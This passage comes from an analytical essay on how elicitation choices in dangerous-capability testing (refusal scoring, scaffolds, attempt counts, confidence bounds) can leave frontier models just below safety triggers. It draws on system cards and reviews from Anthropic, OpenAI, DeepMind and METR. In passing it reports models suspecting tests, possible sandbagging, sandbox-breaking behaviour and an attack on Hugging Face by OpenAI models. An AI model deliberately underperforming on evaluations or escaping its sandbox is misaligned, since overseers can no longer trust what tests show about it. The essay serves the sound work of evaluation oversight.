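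One objection to an upper-bound rule is that a wide interval may reflect a poor test more than a dangerous model. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 originally ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and METR thought the upper end was probably due to having too few long tasks. On the revised task set, the estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes while the upper end fell to about 12 hours. The upper bound would therefore have crossed a 16-hour trigger in the first test but not in the second, despite the higher estimate. An upper-bound rule can burden a developer with unnecessary safeguards, but it also gives the developer a useful incentive to run a larger test, whereas under a lower-bound rule the developer benefits from a small, noisy one.

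Some evaluators already report the range before the point estimate. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it gave the model's 50% horizon as between 75 and 350 minutes, with the point estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes in brackets.

When an outcome is rare, the choice between the point estimate and the upper bound can determine whether a trigger is met. In the biology trial, 5.2% of participants with models completed the work, compared with 6.6% of those without. The ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, and the difference was not statistically significant. If a company's trigger were a doubling of a beginner's chance of success, the point estimate would be far below it and the upper bound above it. The trial found no evidence that the models helped people finish the work, but it was too small to rule out a doubling.

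Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis uses more of the data than the planned comparison but deserves less weight, because the researchers chose it after the trial and it concerns a typical single task, not the whole sequence. It still suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than none.

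On the cell-culture task, whether the result was statistically significant depended on which participants were counted. When people who dropped out counted as failures, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them, and the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. A developer needs to decide whom to count before it sees the data, just as it does with the number of attempts.

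A narrow interval does not rule out under-elicitation. If the model in the earlier example solved 180 of 400 tasks, its score would still be 45%, and the interval would narrow to between 40.2% and 49.9%, just below the trigger. But the interval accounts only for chance in the selection of tasks. If a poor scaffold had lowered the score by ten points, better elicitation would raise it to 55%, and testers could not discover this by adding tasks with the same scaffold.

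## How can these choices keep a model below a trigger?

An invented example shows how ordinary testing choices combine. A developer tests a model on 40 hacking tasks, and the developer's safety obligations begin if the model scores 50%. The model randomly refuses one attempt in five. When it tries, it solves 10 tasks 90% of the time, 20 tasks 30% of the time, and the other 10 never.

If refusals count as failures and the model gets one attempt per task, its expected score is 0.8 × (10 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.3) / 40, or 30%. A helpful-only version would score 37.5%. Suppose the developer could also build a better scaffold that raises the success rate on the 20 middling tasks to 50%, and could allow five attempts per task:

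| Refusals | Scaffold | One attempt per task | Five attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | Basic | 30% | 62% |
| Count as failures | Better | 38% | 71% |
| Removed | Basic | 37.5% | 67% |
| Removed | Better | 47.5% | 73% |

The developer could defend any of these setups. Ordinary customers will encounter the refusals, the basic scaffold allows comparison with earlier models, and a single attempt suits an attacker who would be exposed by a failure. Together, the three choices produce a score of 30% for a model that could score 73%.

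In this example, the number of attempts determines whether the model reaches the trigger. A developer could remove the refusals, build the better scaffold, describe both in its system card as thorough elicitation, and still report a score of 19 out of 40 tasks (47.5%), one short of the trigger.

If the model always refused the same fifth of the tasks, five attempts with the basic scaffold would give about 53% instead of 62%. The result also depends on how the developer accounts for chance. The upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is about 45% for 12 successes in 40 and 53% for 15 in 40. A developer that compared this upper bound with the trigger would therefore owe the duties as soon as it removed the refusals, even with one attempt and the basic scaffold.

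### Intent, convenience and lack of skill

A developer could arrive at the 30% deliberately, by choosing weak settings to stay below the trigger. Its staff could start out in good faith and then stop testing, or settle on a scoring rule, once the result was convenient. Or they could lack the time or skill to do better. PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of AI risks, allows that a developer's failure to bring out dangerous capabilities may be innocent or strategic.

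Tests probably understate a model's capabilities most often because testers lack time or skill. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of the time would fail to draw out models' full capabilities or overlook important threats. Accidents can also lower scores. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. While SecureBio was testing it on biology questions, the product apparently changed and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, without its usual long chains of searches and code. It then scored below o3, an older model, on those questions. SecureBio had o3's results for comparison and had seen the agent work properly on earlier tests, but a tester with neither might have recorded the model as weak.

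Testers can also stop at a convenient result without being dishonest. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) lists "motivated reasoning" among the barriers to good testing. It describes staff who dismiss the first warnings as false alarms, often under a tight deadline, and put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal. They may design new tests for that purpose. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often this happens.

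A milder way to keep a model below a trigger is to check high scores more carefully than low ones. OpenAI once reported that a helpful-only o3 with a browser scored 43% on a test of fixing laboratory protocols, compared with 42% for the median expert. The score fell below 42% after OpenAI did more to exclude answers that the model could have looked up. The correction was probably right, and OpenAI didn't use it to avoid an obligation, since it put ChatGPT agent under its High safeguards for biology anyway. But a team that investigates only surprising successes will push its scores down, even if each decision is reasonable.

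### Evidence that would tell them apart

Nobody can tell from the final score alone which of these explanations applies. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber skills, recommends that the developer document its elicitation and give the report, with transcripts of individual runs, to independent reviewers. It also allows some indirect evidence, such as following METR's elicitation guidelines or passing an audit of the company's quality management.

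Transcripts show how the model failed, so they are good evidence of poor tools or a broken scaffold. They are less useful for showing why the testers stopped, which reviewers would need dated records of every run and of the original test plan to judge. If the testers stopped soon after low scores but continued after high ones, or if the value of k appeared only after the results, convenience would be the likely explanation. More direct evidence of intent would be a message telling staff not to use a scaffold they already had, or high-scoring runs missing from the report.

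A company wants high scores on the benchmarks it advertises, so it has reason to investigate a low one. When GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, for example, OpenAI traced the problem to the harness. A company has much less reason to look for a fault when its model scores low on a threshold evaluation.

A developer might advertise a model's score with maximum reasoning, compaction and a carefully adapted scaffold, then test the same model for dangerous capabilities without any of them. The developer has shown that it can use these methods, so lack of skill can't explain the difference, but lack of time might if different teams ran the tests and the safety team had only a few days. If the developer makes the same mistakes on both kinds of test, incompetence becomes the more likely explanation.

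Threshold evaluations can also use settings that raise a model's score. For the hacking puzzles in ChatGPT agent's evaluation, OpenAI ran each puzzle 16 times and recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (runs). If that means the best 12 of the 16, a puzzle counted as solved when any run succeeded, and a company trying to stay below its High threshold would be unlikely to choose that rule.

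OpenAI had also replaced its puzzles with a harder set, on which models scored roughly 30–50% lower. It reran o3 and o4-mini on the new set, so the comparison between models remained fair. But a trigger score carried over from the old set would have become much harder to reach. Reviewers therefore need to know whether and how a developer adjusted the trigger when it changed the test.

### What a low score is worth to the developer

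Better elicitation costs money, and if testers keep the best result, it can raise the score but not lower it. A higher score can then bring much larger costs.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested protections. The July attack on Hugging Face by other OpenAI models also contributed to the slowdown, so crossing the threshold did not cause all of the delay. After release, OpenAI monitored all of the model's tool use for customers, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says came at a "significant compute cost". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could mistakenly stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's safety requirements slow down releases.

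The incentive can be put as a simple inequality. Let π be the probability that a model really is over the threshold, and q the probability that testing reveals this if so. Let D be the cost of the duties, and H the developer's own expected loss if it releases such a model without them. Ignoring false alarms, the developer's expected cost is the cost of testing plus π × (qD + (1 − q)H). Extra testing that costs Δc and raises q by Δq therefore pays for itself only if

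π × Δq × (H − D) > Δc

In another invented case, π is 30%, the duties (D) cost $20 million, and an extra $1 million of testing raises q from 40% to 90%. The developer gains from the extra testing only if H is more than about $27 million. If H is less than D, the developer saves money by skipping the extra testing, however cheap it is.

H covers only the developer's own losses. Other people would suffer most of the damage from a pandemic or an attack on a power grid, so a developer that counts only its own losses will test less than the public would want.

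Weak testing may only postpone a trigger, since a more capable model can cross it even with poor elicitation. Bova and colleagues model this by placing danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. The probability that the tests miss a crossing altogether is

exp(−A)

where A is the sensitivity of the tests added up over all the levels between the threshold and the model's true level. In one illustration, evaluators have few tests for anything above level 6. A programme that is weak below that level as well misses the crossing about 40% of the time, even when the model reaches level 10. One that is four times as sensitive up to level 6 misses it about 10% of the time. When the two programmes do detect the crossing, the weaker one takes more than twice as long on average. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that a company can gain time from weak testing even if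 it eventually accepts the duties. Time is worth a lot where, as Bova and colleagues assume, being first to market brings a large advantage.

### Why a developer might test hard anyway

Anything that raises H, such as the risk of being sued, makes thorough testing more attractive. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that when Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that the company regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe to release and can't guarantee that it will identify every capability it should restrict.

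Companies going public commonly disclose long lists of risks, so the filing is weak evidence that fear of lawsuits changes how Anthropic tests. But the company now has a great deal to lose. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that the sale valued it at $1.5 trillion and that AI companies already face lawsuits over loss of control of their systems.

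Reputation can work in the same direction, although companies partly share it. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business. A careless developer therefore bears only part of the reputational damage it causes, and the rest can fall on other developers, including careful ones.

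A company may also want to show off a dangerous capability. OpenAI publicized Astra's exploit-writing results in the same announcement where it rated the model Critical. Security teams will pay for a model with these skills, and OpenAI planned to give them access. A high hacking score can therefore be good advertising even though it triggers safety obligations. This incentive is much weaker for biological weapons, because the ability to help a beginner make a virus would not help sell the model.

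### Precautionary ratings

If these counterweights are strong enough, a developer may accept safety obligations before its test results require them. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

The evidence was mixed. Seven outside experts spent three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of the model. They thought it could save researchers with laboratory experience days of work, but it also gave wrong details that could set a moderately experienced person back by months. It did no better than earlier models on a virology test. OpenAI argued that those earlier models had already been on the cusp of High, and that several small improvements could together cross the threshold even if each looked minor. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI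 employee who thought releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as an example for other developers. OpenAI gave the same reasoning for GPT-5.

Anthropic made a similar decision for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy requires stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that reaches certain capability thresholds. Anthropic explains that the requirement also covers a model it has not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" a threshold. It had not determined whether Opus 4 was far enough below, so it released the model under ASL-3 and reserved the right to relax the protections if further tests showed they weren't needed.

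Under a rule like this, a developer can't avoid the duties by not testing, because an untested model remains covered. But a weak test can still release the developer from those duties if it accepts the low score as proof that the model is below the trigger. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need the protections, and later concluded the same about Claude Sonnet 4.

Precaution is also easier when the safeguards are nearly ready. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company began preparing them in anticipation of models after Sonnet 3.7, so it had already done part of the work by the time it released Opus 4. OpenAI announced in June 2025, a month before it released ChatGPT agent, that it was strengthening its biology safeguards. Neither case reveals much about what a company would do if its safeguards were not close to ready.

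Astra is better evidence. OpenAI paused some of its work on the model in August 2026 because, based on expert assessments and test results from the previous few days, it could not rule out Critical capability. It did not wait for the further tests that later confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites this preliminary evidence and the Hugging Face attack as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards more urgently.

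### Does precaution remove the discretion?

Precaution makes the exact trigger score less important, but the company still has to decide how much doubt is enough to act on. OpenAI described both the biology and the cyber results for ChatGPT agent as lower bounds that better elicitation might raise. It took a precautionary approach to biology but rated the model below High in cybersecurity. The difference had a reasonable basis, since the model did about as well as o3 on the hacking puzzles and could not complete a simulated attack on an online retailer even with hints. Still, the decision rested on OpenAI's judgement rather than a fixed rule.

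The wording of the thresholds leaves room for judgement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of a model that "meaningfully" increases an amateur's ability to cause harm with a bioweapon. Someone has to decide how large an increase is meaningful and which weapons count before anyone can say whether a test has ruled out such an increase.

It can also be unclear what a precautionary rating commits a company to. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had, and whether this distinction meant Anthropic had not technically broken an earlier commitment. The forum post *ChatGPT Agent* calls OpenAI's security standard for High models weak and vague, and argues that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it. A cautious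 rating constrains a company less if the company also decides what the rating requires.

Elicitation affects staff's judgement as well as the score. A failed test gives only a lower bound on a model's capability, so "cannot rule out" would apply to almost every model if taken literally. In practice, staff compare the score with the trigger and consider how much they might have missed. In the invented example, a team that saw 47.5% would probably hesitate to rule the capability out, while a team that saw 30% from the same model might feel safe doing so. Precaution therefore offers little protection when elicitation is so weak that nobody suspects a problem.

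The forum post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* accepts weak elicitation as long as the developer is doing the full evaluation properly by the time a model crosses a danger threshold. That is sensible for models far below the threshold, but a developer that uses the weak test to decide when to start the full one may start too late. It could instead schedule the full test by date or by the amount of training computation.

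Developers could also state in advance which results would let them rule a capability out. The forum post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* criticizes Google DeepMind for not doing this with Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind concluded that the model lacked dangerous capabilities in biology and related fields. It published results from six multiple-choice tests but did not compare them with human performance or explain what would change its conclusion.

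## What have developers done and disclosed?

Anthropic has provided some of the clearest evidence that a developer tested its own models too weakly. In an October 2024 review of its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to capability thresholds, the company admitted that some of its evaluations had left out standard elicitation techniques.

### Anthropic's admission

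In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic described the lapse by saying it "may have been able to elicit slightly better model performance" on some evaluations with standard techniques, such as best-of-N and chain-of-thought prompting (telling a model to reason step by step). Anthropic is blunter in the log of policy changes on its website, where it says that some evaluations "lacked some basic elicitation techniques" and names the same two.

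"Slightly better" suggests a small loss, but the log contains no estimate of how much the missing techniques would have added. Both documents conclude that the lapse posed minimal risk, but for different reasons. According to the announcement, the models were still far enough from the thresholds. According to the log, there was little risk of substantial under-elicitation. In the notation used earlier, the announcement's reason is that the distance to the danger level, T − S, was larger than the elicitation gap, G, while the log's reason is that G was probably small. For example, if T is 60, S is 20 and G is 25, the gap is large, but the model is still below the danger level.

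Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, said in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that he didn't believe the log's claim, though he accepted that better elicitation probably wouldn't have taken any model over a threshold. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team replied that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that the risk of crossing them was low. Both therefore disagreed with the log, which still had its original wording in May 2026.

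The judgement that the models were far from the thresholds seems plausible for 2024, particularly since a critic shared it. But Anthropic admitted in the log that it had trouble measuring how far away they were. Its policy required a safety margin to allow for further scaling of its models, but in one area of risk its evaluations were not designed to establish that margin. Anthropic relied on observation and rough predictions instead, because it could not predict the margin with confidence using its techniques.

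The log is also a rare record of how deadlines affect elicitation. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and says it used the extra time to improve elicitation. It then extended the interval between rounds to six months to avoid rushed work. Stein-Perlman thought six months was fine for the time being, but expected it to become too long as models came closer to being dangerous.

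Outsiders would have struggled to discover the missing techniques, which Anthropic had recorded in an internal report. Even Stein-Perlman, an unusually careful reader, had thought the elicitation was better than it was. He had credited the company with using chain-of-thought prompting, based on its policy, its published evaluation report and conversations with its staff, and he corrected this after the admission.

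### When someone else tests the same model

If an outside tester gets a higher score than the developer did from the same model on the same tasks, that is direct evidence of an elicitation gap. Stein-Perlman found such a case in his 2025 review of the leading companies' evaluation reports. On part of RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, Anthropic had reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had previously got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6.

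The two testers' scores differed by 0.30, ten times the difference between the two models. Anyone who relied on Anthropic's figures would have seen a small improvement between models and missed a much larger one available from better testing. The scores alone don't show which part of METR's setup raised the scores. If METR allowed more attempts, for example, the two testers were partly measuring different things.

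The number of attempts a test allows can greatly change the score. According to Stein-Perlman, DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, counting one attempt per task, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. He considers the second figure closer to the model's real usefulness, and criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for allowing only one attempt on similar tasks.

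Stein-Perlman also cited Meta's security tests, which Meta had used to argue that its model lacked dangerous cyber capabilities. Better setups, such as Project Naptime's, got far higher scores on those tests. He thought Meta's conclusion was true but that its evidence didn't support it, because the scores reflected Meta's setup more than what a model could do.

Outside tests can also support a developer's rating. OpenAI judged o3 to be below its High threshold in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The security company Pattern Labs then reported that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The company concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, which fits OpenAI's rating in cybersecurity.

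Agreement like this is reassuring only if the outside testers elicited the model's capabilities well. METR had 15 days to test earlier versions of o3 and the smaller o4-mini. According to OpenAI's summary, METR warned that tests of a finished model allow only limited assurances about safety, and that stronger assurances may need to account for known elicitation gaps.

A more recent disagreement concerns how to interpret a measurement. Anthropic has a threshold for models that double the pace of AI progress. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 said its internal measures did not show a sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Days later, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed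 the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) objects to that decision in the commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

The central estimate is just below the threshold and the upper end is well above it, so the decision could depend on which one Anthropic uses. However, METR may not have measured what the threshold refers to. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that the threshold refers to the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not its researchers' productivity. If researchers work 1.9 times as fast but have to wait for computing power, progress may speed up by less than that.

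### What Stein-Perlman's reviews can show

Stein-Perlman calls his examples of poor elicitation cherry-picked and says companies publish too little for anyone to analyse the problem systematically. The cases show that large gaps have occurred at more than one company, but they can't show how common such gaps are or how large the typical gap is.

In an earlier review from 2024, he tentatively ranked DeepMind's evaluation practices slightly above those of OpenAI and Anthropic, with Meta far behind and most other companies apparently doing nothing. He noted that one good test is worth more than many bad ones, but that he had not worked out which tests were good.

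His other main criticism is that companies rarely explain how their results support their conclusions. OpenAI said that o3 was nearly able to help novices create known biological threats, yet the model matched or beat experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported. Stein-Perlman thought these results, if anything, suggested that o3 did have dangerous capabilities. In cybersecurity, OpenAI argued that its models did not do well enough on professional-level hacking puzzles, but did not say what score would be enough. Its Deep Research product had solved 70% of these puzzles without internet access.

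Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 had a similar gap. The company treated tests on three simulated networks as key evidence about catastrophic cyber risk. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three, and Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7 on all three. Readers could not tell whether Opus 4 had passed them all or, if it had, why it would still be safe.

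A company that faces this criticism could still have tested its model thoroughly and explained its conclusion badly. But if it doesn't say what score would have changed that conclusion, outsiders can't judge whether the likely elicitation gap was large enough to matter.

### Which methods did companies describe?

The Future of Life Institute made a broader comparison in November 2025. It looked for descriptions of elicitation in the documents that eight companies had published about one model each. Its standard was the European Union's code of practice, which calls for state-of-the-art elicitation. It found descriptions from three companies:

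| Method | Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | OpenAI (GPT-5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | pass@5 on long virology tasks | pass@12 on hacking puzzles and simulated networks | 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests |
| Token or time budget | Flexible token limits in hacking tests | None listed | 45-minute and 2-hour runs in AI research tests |
| Scaffold | Resets and automatic summaries in a hacking test | Used "where relevant" | Used in tests of hacking, AI research and deception |
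| Prompting | Revised after studying failures in weapons tests | Used "where relevant" | Used in weapons and hacking tests |
| Helpful-only model | Used in weapons tests | Used "where relevant" | None listed |

For the other five models, Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the institute's entry is "Not Mentioned".

The five companies may have made some effort despite that entry. A company may test its model and publish nothing about it, or keep its methods secret to protect a commercial advantage. But without any description, outsiders have no reason to treat a low score from these companies as evidence of safety.

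A developer's description of its elicitation doesn't prove that the elicitation was good either. The comparison records that OpenAI used scaffolds, prompting and a helpful-only model, but its system card did not specify which of these OpenAI used on which tests. The gpt-oss model had often refused on one biology test and never on the hacking tests, so a reader would need to know whether OpenAI used the helpful-only model on the biology tests.

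More specific disclosures are more useful. For example, DeepMind's AI research tests used either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Both total about 32 hours, so DeepMind could compare many short attempts with fewer long ones. Outsiders can see from these numbers that DeepMind considered both options, and can ask what an eight-hour run would have added.

Helpful-only versions are the only example of extra training in the comparison. None of the three entries mentions training a model on the dangerous task itself, which OpenAI had done for gpt-oss.

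### System cards in 2026

The models in that comparison are now old. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released within ten days of one another. The cards for 2026 models include some specific settings. The table also includes gpt-oss, from 2025, as an example of fine-tuning:

| Setting | Model | What the developer disclosed |
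|---|---|---|
| Attempts | GPT-5.3-Codex | 16 runs of each hacking puzzle, reported as pass@12 |
| Scaffold and tools | GPT-5.3-Codex | A scaffold and a Linux machine with common attack tools |
| Token budget | Claude Opus 4.8 | An unlimited budget in one test |
| Helpful-only model | Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Used to test how well the model could run a covert influence campaign |
| Check for refusals and sandbagging | Claude Opus 4.6 | A review of 1,000 transcripts, some from a helpful-only version |
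| Fine-tuning | gpt-oss | Reinforcement learning on biology and hacking tasks |

Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, published on 28 May 2026, gave a limit of one million tokens for that test. Six days later, Anthropic corrected this to an unlimited budget and recorded the change at the front of the card. A reader of the original version could have wrongly concluded that the token budget had limited the model's performance.

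Anthropic reports that the fully trained Claude Opus 5 refused to take part in the influence-campaign test. The helpful-only version tried, but was well below the level needed to run such a campaign by itself. Because Anthropic also used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, it could report that the helpful-only Opus 5.5 was slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1 and more capable than Opus 5.

Anthropic looked for refusals and sandbagging when it tested Opus 4.6 for dangerous capabilities. According to the method quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic took a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from the final model, a helpful-only version and two partly trained versions. It then used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to look for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or unusually low effort to help.

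A check like this can catch a test that scored refusals as failures. It is much less likely to catch a weak scaffold or a small token budget, because a model that attempts the task and fails for either of those reasons shows no sign of refusing. It can also miss sandbagging that leaves no trace in the transcript.

### Signs of under-elicitation in the newest cards

The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports an exercise in which teams of scientists used the model for 16 hours on one of two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth elements. Anthropic used the results to help judge whether the model could assist with novel biological weapons, a threshold it calls CB-2. Graders estimated the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and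 Anthropic decided the model had not reached the threshold.

According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the teams had "significant operational issues", which Anthropic said came from specific products and tools and not necessarily from the model. The exercise may therefore have understated what the teams could do with better software. Anthropic's disclosure is useful because readers can see from it which way the result is likely to be wrong, but an estimate of how many hours the teams lost would make it more useful.

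Anthropic also found scientific weaknesses, which may be harder to fix than the operational problems. The model cited literature of only superficial relevance and overestimated the novelty of minor variations, and a more reliable product wouldn't obviously improve either. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is probably below CB-2, but asks what higher number would have put it over the threshold. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the operational problems could have affected the decision.

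Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was below the CB-2 threshold partly because it differed only modestly from an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, and shared several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. But if Anthropic had under-elicited both models in the same way, the comparison would look just as reassuring.

Developers sometimes remove safeguards to make a comparison fair. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 published software flaws. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards disabled.

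The newest models also more often show signs of suspecting that they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards, did so more often than any other recent Claude model. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes a similar finding from OpenAI about GPT-6.2 Astra and notes that its results on some biology tests fell slightly. He worries about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The fall could equally be due to chance or a change in the setup, and it didn't affect the safeguards, since OpenAI still rated the model High in biology. But if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, a developer could disclose every setting accurately and still report a score that is too low.

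### Ratings of safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI rated what 12 companies promise in their published safety frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

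Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere had the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall reflects commitments that at least one competitor had already made. On risk analysis and evaluation, which includes thresholds and safety margins, the median was 17%, and a company that combined the best practices would have scored only 39%.

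These scores are only indirect evidence about elicitation. Stelling and colleagues rated written commitments, which a company may exceed or fail to keep, and looked for the presence of a commitment more than its quality. They also acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Anthropic received the highest rating in 2025, after admitting in 2024 that it had omitted basic techniques from its tests, so a high rating can't settle how well a company elicits capabilities.

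The ratings are more informative about how much discretion companies keep. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. If a framework has neither a firm rule nor an auditor, staff can settle for a weak test without breaking any written commitment.

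### Does any of this show intent?

This evidence doesn't show that any developer deliberately weakened a test to keep a model below a trigger. The techniques missing from Anthropic's tests and the low RE-Bench scores could have resulted from lack of time or skill, or from a team that stopped once the result was convenient. The public documents don't include the internal messages or dated records of test runs that would distinguish these explanations.

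Some evidence suggests that developers do not generally try to avoid triggering safety obligations. Anthropic missed a deadline and used the extra days to improve its elicitation, which could only have made high scores more likely. In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and High in AI self-improvement. It was the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a High rating in self-improvement. These decisions are weaker evidence of what either company would do if a rating threatened to stop a profitable release.

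One accusation of bad faith turned out to be mistaken. Anthropic's first policy put a threshold for autonomous AI at a 50% success rate on a set of tasks. A later report described a 50% score on five such tasks as only a "yellow line", an early warning that the threshold might be near. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic had misrepresented its own threshold, and wrote that he would have called it a lie if the staff he spoke to had not seemed genuinely confused.

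Another reader then checked the original policy and found that it called its five listed tasks examples and placeholders. The policy was ambiguous, and Anthropic had not clearly changed it. Stein-Perlman apologized and corrected his public statements. No model had reached the 50% score, even though a model could pass a task by succeeding in just one of ten attempts.

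## How much elicitation effort is enough?

Testers can always find some further way to improve a model's performance, so they need a rule for when to stop. Google DeepMind's researchers conclude in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that there is "no clear boundary" and that the right amount of effort is an open question. A developer still has to choose, and at least five standards are plausible:

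| Standard | Testers have done enough when |
|---|---|
| Match the attacker | They have tried as hard as the people they are worried about could |
| Match expected use | Their setup resembles the way customers will use the model |
| Use the best known methods | They have applied the strongest techniques available |
| Spend a fixed budget | They have used up a set amount of time, money or tokens |
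| Reach a plateau | Further work has stopped raising the score |

### Matching the attacker

DeepMind's definition of elicitation comes closest to this standard. The target is the score a model would reach after about as much improvement as a motivated bad actor would make.

The developer first has to decide which attackers are relevant. Stelling and colleagues gave one company 75% on this point. The company had promised to test with the resources that relevant attackers would have, but it hadn't explained what it thought those resources were. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would fix these before testing, much as medical researchers file an analysis plan before a trial. That would make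 it harder to choose a weak attacker after seeing the score.

Even when the testers know their attacker, equal effort leaves a lot to luck. Suppose the testers and N attackers all work equally hard, independently of one another, and are equally likely to find a good method. The chance that the testers' result is the best is

1 / (N + 1)

which is 50% with one attacker and 10% with nine. Testers who want an upper limit on what attackers could achieve therefore have to outdo them.

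DeepMind calls putting more effort into elicitation than an attacker would "likely too conservative" and a poor use of effort. That seems reasonable when the attacker is a government, whose effort a company may be unable to exceed anyway. Zhang notes that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. But a company can exceed a lone amateur's effort fairly easily, and the extra effort seems worthwhile in that case.

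### Matching expected use

The right level of elicitation depends partly on what the testers want to know. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to elicit a model to the level relevant to their question, which may be below the model's upper limit. For example, evaluators who want to learn how well a model serves customers should use prompts and conversations like those of real customers.

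Testers running a threshold evaluation should usually try harder than a typical customer would, because someone planning an attack will do so and will also look for ways round refusals. Typical customer use is a better standard for measuring how often a model makes mistakes in ordinary work.

### Using the best known methods

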